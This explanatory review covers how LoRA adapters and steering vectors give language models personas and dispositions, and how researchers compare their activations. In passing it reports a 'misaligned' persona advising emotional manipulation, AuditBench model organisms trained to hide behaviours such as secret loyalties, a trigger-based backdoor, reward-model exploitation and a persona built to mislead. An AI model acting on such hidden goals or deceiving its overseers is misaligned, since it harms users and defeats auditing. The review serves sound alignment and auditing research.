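# Giving a language model different behavioural dispositions with small adapters, and reading the differences inside it

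## Background: one model, many trained variants

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. People who want a different assistant can freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. They usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The frozen model is called the base model, and each adapter turns it into a different adapted model.

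Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used LoRA adapters to give Llama 3.1 8B eleven personas (characters that the model presents). When they asked the base model where to buy steroids, it answered "I can't help with that." With a caring adapter, the model gently suggested healthier approaches. With a sarcastic one, it joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and mentioned legal supplements. All three replies are refusals, so arguably only the manner has changed.

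That is harder to say of their "misaligned" persona. When asked how to assert control in a relationship, the base model recommended clear boundaries, respect and compromise, while the misaligned version recommended using passive-aggressive comments to make the partner feel guilty and withholding affection until the partner gave in.

What differs inside two such variants, and is it a difference in values? A disposition, such as sarcasm, is a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. A value is something a model treats as worth pursuing or protecting when it makes choices. Training might have produced a new value, a habit of phrasing, or a convincing imitation of a villain, and a few transcripts are not enough to distinguish between these.

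Developers do this kind of training to shape their products. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes "character training" as the part of a model's later training that sets its personality and values. Anthropic introduced it with its Claude 3 models, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness and hoping that a settled character would help an assistant handle unforeseen situations. Lambert suspects that companies will use it more to hold users' interest than for safety, and notes that the same methods can instil any trait, good or bad. Safety researchers instil bad traits on purpose to build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property, and use them to test auditing tools. If a tool finds nothing in an ordinary assistant, it may have failed or there may have been nothing to find, but researchers can score it on whether it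 detects a behaviour they planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used LoRA adapters to build 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess when asked.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both work largely by multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Fine-tuning changes these matrices, and a LoRA adapter adds to them.

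Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an increment and adds it, so that, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule, at any one position:

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention increment + feed-forward increment

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and position is an activation. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

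Each layer adds its output to the stream, so whatever an adapter writes at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless something in between cancels it. Later layers receive only the total and cannot access one earlier layer's contribution separately. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) aims to remove this limitation with a different design. A researcher who looks only at layer 20 also cannot tell which layer produced an unusual activation there.

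### Three ways to fine-tune

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The trainer supplies prompts and finished responses, and training adjusts the weights to make each successive token of the response more probable. The training data includes no examples of what to avoid.

Preference training supplies both. Each training item is a prompt with two candidate responses, called "chosen" and "rejected" (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Maiya and colleagues had a larger model play each persona and used its responses as the chosen ones, while the unmodified student model supplied the rejected ones. The labels don't imply moral approval or disapproval, and for the misaligned persona the chosen response was the harmful one.

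The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, p_ref is the reference model's probability for the same response, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket, which is the gap between the two logarithms, becomes 1.386. With β at 0.1 the loss falls only to 0.626, so training still pushes strongly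 to widen the gap. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Trainers therefore often add an imitation term on the chosen response, as Maiya and colleagues did.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from an automatic check, as with a maths answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which response people would prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and hard optimisation leads the language model to exploit them. The symptoms Lambert lists are repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers.

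The standard remedy is a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice the trainer samples responses from the model in training, computes log p − log p_ref for each and takes the average, then subtracts β times that average from the reward. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows quickly when the new model favours text that the reference model considered very unlikely. One can write down the best possible result exactly:

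p(response) ∝ p_ref(response) · exp(reward / β)

For example, suppose the reference model gives a kind reply a probability of 0.9 and a cruel reply 0.1, and the reward is 1 for the cruel reply and 0 for the kind one. With β at 1, the best policy is cruel about 23% of the time. With β at 0.1, it is cruel more than 99.9% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Real models give every token a nonzero probability, so the penalty discourages large departures from the reference model but does not rule them out. DPO aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model, and its β has the same role.

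A KL penalty constrains a model's outputs on the training prompts but doesn't directly limit its activations or its behaviour on other prompts. Still, drift on the training prompts is a good predictor of some kinds of unintended change. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which divergence measured only on the new task tracked how much old skill a model lost, with an R² of 0.96.

The training method affects how far learning carries over to new situations, too. Lambert also describes a study in which Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate city streets with compass directions, then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. This result concerns a navigation skill and doesn't establish a general rule about character. But a disposition by definition holds in new situations, so two adapters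 that give matching answers on their training prompts may still differ in whether the disposition carries over.

### Directions in activation space

Researchers who look inside a model usually treat an activation as a vector and study its direction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the similarity is 0 because the vectors are at right angles. It is exactly 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way although the second is twice as long, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions. Lambert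 cites a real case near −1, in which Feng and colleagues found a similarity of −0.843 between a model's directions for "outgoing" and "solitary".

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.02 of zero, whereas two random arrows on a page often point in roughly similar directions. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between two activation directions is therefore much higher than chance would produce, though the directions are still far from identical. This comparison with chance is approximate, because real activations cluster in some directions more than random ones would.

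A steering vector is a fixed vector that one adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Lambert describes the recipe of Chen and colleagues for personality traits. A language model first writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model then responds under both, and the researchers record its activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each response. Finally they subtract:

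steering vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

If the two averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the steering vector would be (4, 0). The second coordinate, which might relate to the topic, is the same in both sets, so it cancels. Removing what the sets share is useful, but the subtraction also keeps anything else that differs consistently between them. If the sycophantic replies are also longer, the "sycophancy" vector will partly represent length.

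Steering adds the vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activation at each generation step. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In Lambert's illustration with an "evil" vector, α = 0.5 gives slightly worse advice, 1.5 gives suggestions of manipulation, and 2.5 gives extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. These numbers do not transfer between models. Maiya and colleagues, using a variant of the method, needed strengths of 0.7, 4.0 and 525 to get similar responses from three different models.

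Ablating a direction means measuring how much of the activation lies along it and subtracting that amount. Ablating the horizontal direction turns both (3, 4) and (−7, 4) into (0, 4), whereas steering with a negative α would move both by the same distance. (Some researchers reset the component to its usual average instead of zero, which disturbs the model less.) Ablation tests whether a direction contributes to a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the direction or on something else that the deletion damaged. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar test on narrowly fine-tuned models. Removing the constant shift that fine-tuning had produced in their activations made them worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text.

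### Why the variants should share a base

A base model and an adapted version of it split a sentence into the same tokens and have the same layers, so each produces an activation vector at, say, layer 16 and token 5. Subtracting the base model's vector from the adapted model's gives the activation difference there, and a researcher can repeat this at every layer and token. The differences for two adapters on the same base can also be compared directly. All the models must be given the same text. If each writes its own reply, the activations will differ partly because the words differ.

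The subtraction also requires each coordinate to mean the same thing in both models. This is largely true of fine-tuned variants, since they start from identical weights and usually stay close to them. Coordinates in unrelated models don't correspond in this way. For example, one model might represent flattery as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). Subtraction would then give (1, −1), which looks like a large difference but reflects only the choice of coordinates.

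Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two versions of it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended it to models with no common ancestor, which took considerable work. Llama and Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, split text into different tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to match up stretches of text. They then trained a shared dictionary of features on 100 million pairs of activations. To check the alignment, they translated a sycophancy vector from Llama into Qwen's coordinates, and Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. This shows that the comparison is possible, but every finding depends on how good the learned translation is.

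Variants trained from the same base model can be compared without translating between their internal representations. But the differences between them can include side effects of training, such as changes in response length or formatting, or a general drift towards the style of the model that wrote the training examples. To isolate the target disposition, a study also needs a control adapter trained by the same procedure on data without that disposition.

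## Low-rank adapters: what they add to a model

Most of the adapters that researchers compare, controls included, are LoRA adapters. For a frozen weight matrix W and two thin trained matrices B and A, the adapted matrix is:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as some of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B do. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The trainer chooses the rank r and a constant α that sets the overall scale. W contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each contain 32,768, so the adapter trains 65,536 numbers for this matrix, or 0.39% of what full fine-tuning would train.

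An input to the matrix first passes through A, which reduces its 4,096 numbers to r. B expands those r numbers back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to W's output. The adapter's contribution here is always a combination of the r columns of B, so the rank limits how many independent directions it can vary in. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

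The rank limit applies to each matrix separately, and a model has hundreds of them. Even a rank-1 adapter on all of Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trained numbers, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines. An adapter this size is still small enough that one server can hold a base model and many adapters, and use a different adapter for each request.

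LoRA (Hu and colleagues, 2021) was one of several efficient ways to adapt a large model. Earlier adapters were small new layers inserted between the frozen ones. Ben Zaken and colleagues (2022) trained only the biases, which are constants that some layers add to their outputs, and a new output layer for each task. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and train an edit to the activations. ReFT (Wu and colleagues, 2024) learns a low-rank edit that can depend on the input, while LoFiT (Yin and colleagues, 2024) adds fixed vectors at a few attention heads.

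### The rank-1 case

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Ignoring the scale, the adapter computes the dot product of a and the input, then adds that multiple of b to the output. If b = (1, 2) and a = (3, 1), the input (1, 0) gives a dot product of 3, so the adapter adds 3b, or (3, 6). The input (0, 1) gives 1, so it adds (1, 2). For (1, −3) it adds nothing, and for (−1, 0) it adds −3b, which points the opposite way. The input can change only how much of b is added. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight such pairs, so it can mix eight directions in proportions that depend on the input.

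Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used this simplicity to study what training had changed. They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, DeepSeek R1. The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. It covers seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so its state at any token is 448 numbers, each a strength like the 3 and the 1 above. One of these numbers was high mainly at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking their work.

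Reading these numbers is easier than showing what they do. An automated classifier judged only 22% of them to have a single clear meaning. When Ward and colleagues used the adapter's directions as steering vectors, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and the results were inconclusive. (Rank-1 adapters can also cause broad misalignment, which a later section covers.)

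### Adapters that behave like steering vectors

A higher rank allows more variety, but training doesn't necessarily use it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Out-of-context reasoning is the ability to pick up something the fine-tuning data imply but never state. In one task, the training examples always show the safe option being chosen over the risky one, without labelling either, and the test is whether the model then describes itself as cautious. In another, the model learns the distances from known cities to "City 12345" and must work out which city that is.

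An adapter on one layer often did as well on these tests as adapters on all layers, so Wang and colleagues could look directly at the vector it added at each token. They collected 40 of these vectors, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, which means the adapter used roughly one direction across both texts, out of the 64 it could have used.

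They then replaced the adapter with a constant vector in that direction, which also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. For the cautious model, the tokens closest to the extracted vector included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce". They also trained vectors from scratch and added them only at certain tokens. These vectors matched or outperformed the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks.

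Adding the same vector to every prompt can still produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In a backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector, added at the last token of every prompt, achieved this almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector probably changes which earlier tokens the base model attends to from the last position, so it affects the choice only when the trigger is one of them. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence for this, because restoring the original attention queries removed the effect.

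### Splitting an adapter's effect in two

Those experiments concern mostly single-layer adapters in one model. In November 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, examined ordinary rank-8 adapters on every layer of 18 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They split what the adapter adds at each matrix into two parts. If z is the activation that enters the matrix and μ is the average of z over many inputs, then, with the scale absorbed into B,

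BA·z = BA·μ + BA·(z − μ)

BA·μ is the shared component, a vector that is the same for every input. BA·(z − μ) is the input-specific component, which averages to zero across inputs.

In the rank-1 example, suppose the matrix's input is (10, 1) for one prompt and (10, −1) for another. The adapter adds 31b for the first and 29b for the second. The average input is (10, 0), so the shared component is 30b, and the input-specific components are b and −b. The shared component accounts for 99.9% of the squared length of what the adapter adds.

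In the trained adapters it accounted for 89% on average. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because activations tend to have a large average in common, which makes even an adapter that has learned nothing push most inputs the same way. Gröger and colleagues measured how closely each input's activation difference matched the average difference. On the tasks, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for trained adapters and 0.84 for adapters with random weights. On the behaviours the gap was wider, at 0.84 against 0.66. Deleting each part and testing what the model can still do gives better evidence.

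They did this for 17 tasks with known answers, such as science questions and topic classification, and for 9 behaviours. Four of the behaviours are traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points. Three are transformations of the input, such as copying it or returning its last word. The other two, a letter cipher and a table that assigns an unrelated word to each first letter, are arbitrary maps. The percentages below are shares of the adapter's gain over the base model.

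| Training target | Gain kept with only the shared component | Gain kept with the shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 arbitrary maps | 74% | 26% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because the two parts can partly substitute for each other. Either one alone gives most of the gain on the tasks. The traits depend more on the shared component, since removing it eliminates two thirds of the gain.

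The transformations gave the most surprising result. Copying requires a different output for every input, yet constant vectors were almost enough. The base model can already copy text, so the adapter only has to switch copying on. Constant vectors did worst on the maps, which contain associations that the base model could not have known. They kept 84% of the gain on the cipher and 64% on the word table.

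These percentages depend on some choices in the method. Gröger and colleagues computed μ at the last token of the prompt. When they averaged over all prompt tokens instead, the shared component alone kept 55% of the gain on the traits. On the tasks, removing one component from the last token and a separately estimated one from the earlier tokens left 84% of the gain, not 61%. Mistral-7B was an exception to the averages. Across the traits and transformations, its adapter kept 47% of its gain with only the shared component and 18% without it, so it needed both the shared component and the remainder.

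A smaller concern is that three of the traits were scored by word overlap with reference answers, which is crude. But a language detector gave a similar result for French (99% with only the shared component and 16% without it).

Most of an adapter's effect arises while the model processes the prompt. On six tasks and behaviours, an adapter active only during the prompt kept 83% of its gain, and one active only during the response kept 12%. A researcher who compares activations only on the response tokens could therefore miss the stage where the adapter matters most.

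### The shift adapter

If constant vectors account for most of an adapter's effect, one can train them directly. Gröger and colleagues call the result a shift adapter. It adds one trained vector to each layer's output, and that vector is the same for every input and token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this means 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 numbers in total. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

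On the 17 tasks, the shift adapter reached a mean accuracy of 74.6%, the rank-8 LoRA 74.5% and the base model 62.0%. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The two methods also corrected largely the same mistakes. Of the questions the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method got 82% right, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two LoRA runs with different random seeds agreed to the same degree.

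The shift adapter matches LoRA less closely on the behaviours. With the same 160 training examples, the two methods gained equally on the traits, and the shift adapter was only slightly behind on the transformations. On the maps, the shift adapter gained 0.68 and LoRA gained 0.87, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right.

A shift adapter is in effect a set of steering vectors learned in training rather than computed by subtracting average activations. Over the nine behaviours, the shift adapter scored 0.68 on average and the best of three extracted vectors scored 0.17. If an extracted steering vector fails to produce a disposition, a trained one may still succeed.

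The shift adapter also resembles bias-only training, but existing biases sit inside a layer, where attention or the feed-forward network can make the same change to a bias have different effects for different inputs. Thirteen of the 18 models have no biases to train.

### What was already in the base model

A shift adapter adds the same vectors whatever the prompt, so if the adapted model answers two prompts differently, the frozen base model must have computed the difference. The shift adapter matches LoRA on the tasks, which is therefore good evidence that the base model already had much of the required ability and that training mainly got the model to use it.

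Constants can also store a little new information, so Gröger and colleagues checked whether the shift adapter was just memorising. When they trained it on 8 of the 26 entries in the word table, it answered 28% of prompts correctly for those entries and 0.1% for the rest. By contrast, when they trained it on 8 examples of a trait, it reached 59% of the gain that 80 examples gave, measured entirely on new prompts.

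They also found a case in which the base model apparently lacked the ability, using published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, a LoRA could make the model answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems. The LoRA's shared component alone produced none of them, and a shift adapter produced seven or eight. By 105 billion tokens, the shared component alone produced 37 to 40. So LoRA can teach a model something that a constant shift cannot bring out, at least early in pretraining.

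The experiment's design partly determined the conclusion about the traits. The base model itself wrote the training answers, under a system prompt that asked for the trait, so it could evidently produce them already. The traits are also matters of style, such as answering in French or as a pirate, which tell us little about what a model would pursue or protect. Maiya and colleagues trained their personas on another model's responses, and the split could be different for adapters like those.

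Gröger and colleagues also conclude that a connected region of vectors, rather than a single direction, produces each behaviour. They trained shift adapters for the same trait with different random seeds, and the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.13 in one model to 0.91 in another. Both vectors in a pair produced the trait, and so did the points on the straight line between them. They typically had to rotate a vector by about 44 degrees before the trait lost half its strength. On a smaller scale, Wang and colleagues also found that their trained vectors for one function differed widely between seeds.

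Suppose the shared components of a caring adapter and a cautious adapter have a cosine similarity of 0.2. That might reflect their different dispositions, but two caring adapters trained with different seeds might be just as far apart, so we need the similarity between seeds to interpret the 0.2. Comparing only the shared components also leaves out part of what produces the trait, since a third of the trait gain survived without the shared component.

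### Does LoRA learn what full fine-tuning learns?

Post-training usually updates all of a model's weights. Thinking Machines compared this full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every setting. In supervised fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning after the same number of examples if two conditions held.

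The adapter had to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward networks, which contain most of the weights. An attention-only adapter at rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward-only adapter at rank 128, although they were about the same size. The adapter also needed enough capacity for the dataset, and once it ran out, it learned more slowly than full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, and a rank-1 adapter was enough to match full fine-tuning on maths problems. Thinking Machines explains that, with the usual algorithms, each attempt at a problem yields about one bit of information, because the model learns little more than whether the attempt went well. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters to store them in.

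LoRA still differed from full fine-tuning in practice. Its best learning rate was about ten times as high, and large batches sometimes hurt its performance more, whatever its rank.

A poorly chosen learning rate can look like a difference between methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 84.6% to 82.6% at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. But both methods ran at four times their best learning rate, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the learning rate could account for the whole gap. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) retested nine versions of LoRA that had been proposed as improvements. After tuning, the best scores of all nine and plain LoRA were within 1% to 2% of each other.

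### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well yet produce different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The directions are called singular vectors. Full fine-tuning barely changed the directions of the strongest pieces in each matrix, whereas LoRA introduced strong new pieces that resembled none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues named these new pieces intruder dimensions.

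By the paper's definition, a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold, such as 0.5. An intruder can't be perpendicular to all the original singular vectors, because together they span the whole space, but its similarity with each can be low. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 directions has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

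Intruders are one cause of forgetting, in which a model gets worse at what it could do before. In one LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on maths, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths test accuracy by only 0.1%.

LoRA still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in most of the single-task comparisons. It caused more when the learning rate was high, and when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. Each task in that sequence added its own intruder dimensions.

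How common intruders are depends heavily on the model and the settings. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a condition for when they appear:

(α/r) · σ₁(BA) > θ

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's product BA, and θ is a threshold calculated for each layer from the pretrained weights alone. The predicted point was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers. With one training recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in none of the layers of OLMo-2-7B, 8% to 17% of layers in the Qwen and Llama models, and 91% of layers in Mistral-7B.

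Halving the learning rate brought Mistral down to 27% and reduced its forgetting by about three quarters, with no loss of accuracy on maths. Full fine-tuning of the Qwen and Llama models stayed 100 to 200 times below the threshold because it spread its changes over about 350 to 385 directions per matrix.

These results are compatible with those of Thinking Machines, which measured how well a model learns new data. The intruder results concern the form of the weight change and its effect on older abilities, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in models that had learned their new task as well as fully fine-tuned ones. In practice, though, learning well and avoiding intruders are somewhat at odds, because LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning to learn as well, and a higher learning rate makes intruders more likely.

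### From adapters to ordinary post-training

So a disposition trained into an adapter may be a good model of one that ordinary post-training would produce, depending on what a researcher measures. Findings about how well a model learns the target behaviour probably carry over when Thinking Machines' two conditions hold. Those conditions are less likely to hold for a commercial assistant, which goes through several stages of training on far more data.

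The evidence on activations is mixed. Gröger and colleagues found that full fine-tuning moved activations in nearly as uniform a direction as LoRA did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the shared change. Random adapters reach 0.84, so this is only weak support. They could not delete the shared component of a fully fine-tuned model, because full fine-tuning changes every weight. The closest they came was training the same matrices without the low-rank limit.

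Without the rank limit, the shared component made up 95% of what the update added, a larger share than with LoRA, but on its own it kept only 69% of the trait gain, compared with 87% with LoRA. In one small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, it kept 93% of the gain on traits and transformations with LoRA and 2% without the rank limit. Experiments with LoRA may therefore exaggerate how much of a disposition a constant vector can explain.

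Side effects carry over less well between full fine-tuning and LoRA than the target behaviour does. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) includes a small comparison of how training on one task or language affects others. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.83 and were almost identical on average, but the methods agreed on whether a given score went up or down in only about 67% of cases. A drop in honesty after training a model to be sarcastic would be this kind of side effect. The overall amount of change may differ too. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does.

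Findings about weights need the most care. An auditing tool that searches for unusually strong new directions in the weight matrices might do very well on LoRA model organisms, such as the 56 in AuditBench, but miss the same hidden behaviour in a fully fine-tuned model. It might also flag harmless adapters. Testing the tool on a control adapter with the same rank, scale and learning rate would reveal these false alarms, but testing whether it works without LoRA would require a fully fine-tuned model organism.

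## What a disposition is, how it differs from a value, and how it is measured

Researchers have to decide what counts as having a disposition before they can score an auditing tool or say that two adapters differ in character. One reply can't show that a model has a disposition, because a disposition affects behaviour across different situations. A cautious model would hedge a medical answer and would also check before deleting a file, though the two responses might have no words in common.

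*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) describes the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 view that different situations can activate the same tendency in a person, even though their words, tone and actions vary. An agreeable person might comfort someone in one situation and propose a compromise in another, and Allport would attribute both to one trait because they serve the same function. Attributing a disposition to a model therefore means predicting what it would do across a wide range of situations, of which a test can sample only a few.

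### Style, role, capability and value

Maiya and colleagues put a request for steroids to their adapted models, and the replies are a useful check on these definitions. The caring and sarcastic models each declined in their own way, and a casual one replied, "Honestly, I'm not really comfortable helping with that." The base model also refused. All four made the same decision, so someone who recorded only that would miss the differences in character that show in their tone.

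Tone, vocabulary, length and formatting make up a model's style. A style is one kind of disposition, since a sarcastic model tends to be sarcastic whether the user asks about steroids or spreadsheets. But we can infer little about values from these replies. A model that would protect the user even if that displeased them, and one that merely phrases things gently, would write much the same gentle refusal to this prompt.

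To tell a gentle manner from a protective value, one needs a prompt on which the two lead to different decisions. Suppose a user with chest pain wants to hear that it is nothing. A model with only the gentle manner might reassure them, while a model that treats the user's health as worth protecting would tell them to get medical help. That value would also explain other dispositions, such as refusing to help with steroids and questioning a crash diet, and it predicts decisions even where the manner gives no guidance.

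*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines values more loosely, as "normative considerations stated or demonstrated in model responses". By that definition, the caring reply does express a value. This makes values easier to count, but a model could express care in every conversation and still drop it as soon as it conflicted with something else.

Some adapters clearly change decisions. The project *persona cartography charting language model personality* trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five, the personality dimensions that psychologists use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Lowering agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B made it comply with harmful requests more often. The project's definition of agreeableness included both altruism and compliance, and the loss of altruism may have mattered more, since a less compliant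 model would be expected to refuse more. Raising agreeableness made the model comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) less often, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. These adapters therefore changed more than style, though a general shift in how readily the model refuses would fit the results about as well as a change in its values.

A trained disposition, unlike a prompted role, can persist without an instruction. Maiya and colleagues tested this by adding one of eight instructions to break character to each of 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its "real identity". A separate classifier then used each reply to predict which of eleven personas the model had. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering vectors preserved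 the persona better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and trained adapters were the most robust on average.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the adapted model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier still recognised the persona, with F1 scores (an accuracy measure where 1 means no errors) of 0.86 to 0.95 for the three models. This is good evidence that the persona no longer needs a prompt, but weaker evidence about the model's decisions, because the classifier can recognise a persona from tone alone. Persistence may also depend on the character. *Character training side effects* reports that a model trained to be loving resisted contrary prompts better than the same model trained to be misaligned.

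A disposition is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do (its capability), and test scores reflect both. With the misaligned persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Maiya and colleagues suspect that this drop was partly by design, because the persona's description tells the model to give plausible but misleading information. Qwen's results fit that explanation, since its MMLU score barely moved (74.1% to 73.5%) while its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 35.6%. If an adapted model recovers its score when given a strong reason to answer correctly, it had kept the knowledge but was disposed not to use it.

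### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to measure a disposition is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The model rates statements such as "I worry about things", usually on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait.

A model that tends to agree with everything will then appear to have whatever trait the statements describe. Questionnaire designers guard against this with reverse-keyed items. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it, so a neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this to split a set of answers into two parts. If F is the average raw rating on forward items, R is the average on reverse items and 3 is the midpoint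 of the scale,

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Someone who worries a lot might answer 4 to the forward item and 2 to the reversed one, which gives a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, both would score 4 for neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation between the average answers to forward and reverse items was −0.82 among people, as expected if they respond to the content, but +0.68 among models. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. Some models leaned towards disagreeing, so eagerness to please doesn't fully explain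 the bias. The bias was weaker in the proprietary models but still present.

Adapters trained hard on one trait may well differ more in the trait itself than these 56 separate models did. The problem could still arise, though, because a sycophantic adapter might raise agreement with every item. The model would then appear more worried on the half of the questionnaire where agreement indicates worry, and calmer on the other half. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal this.

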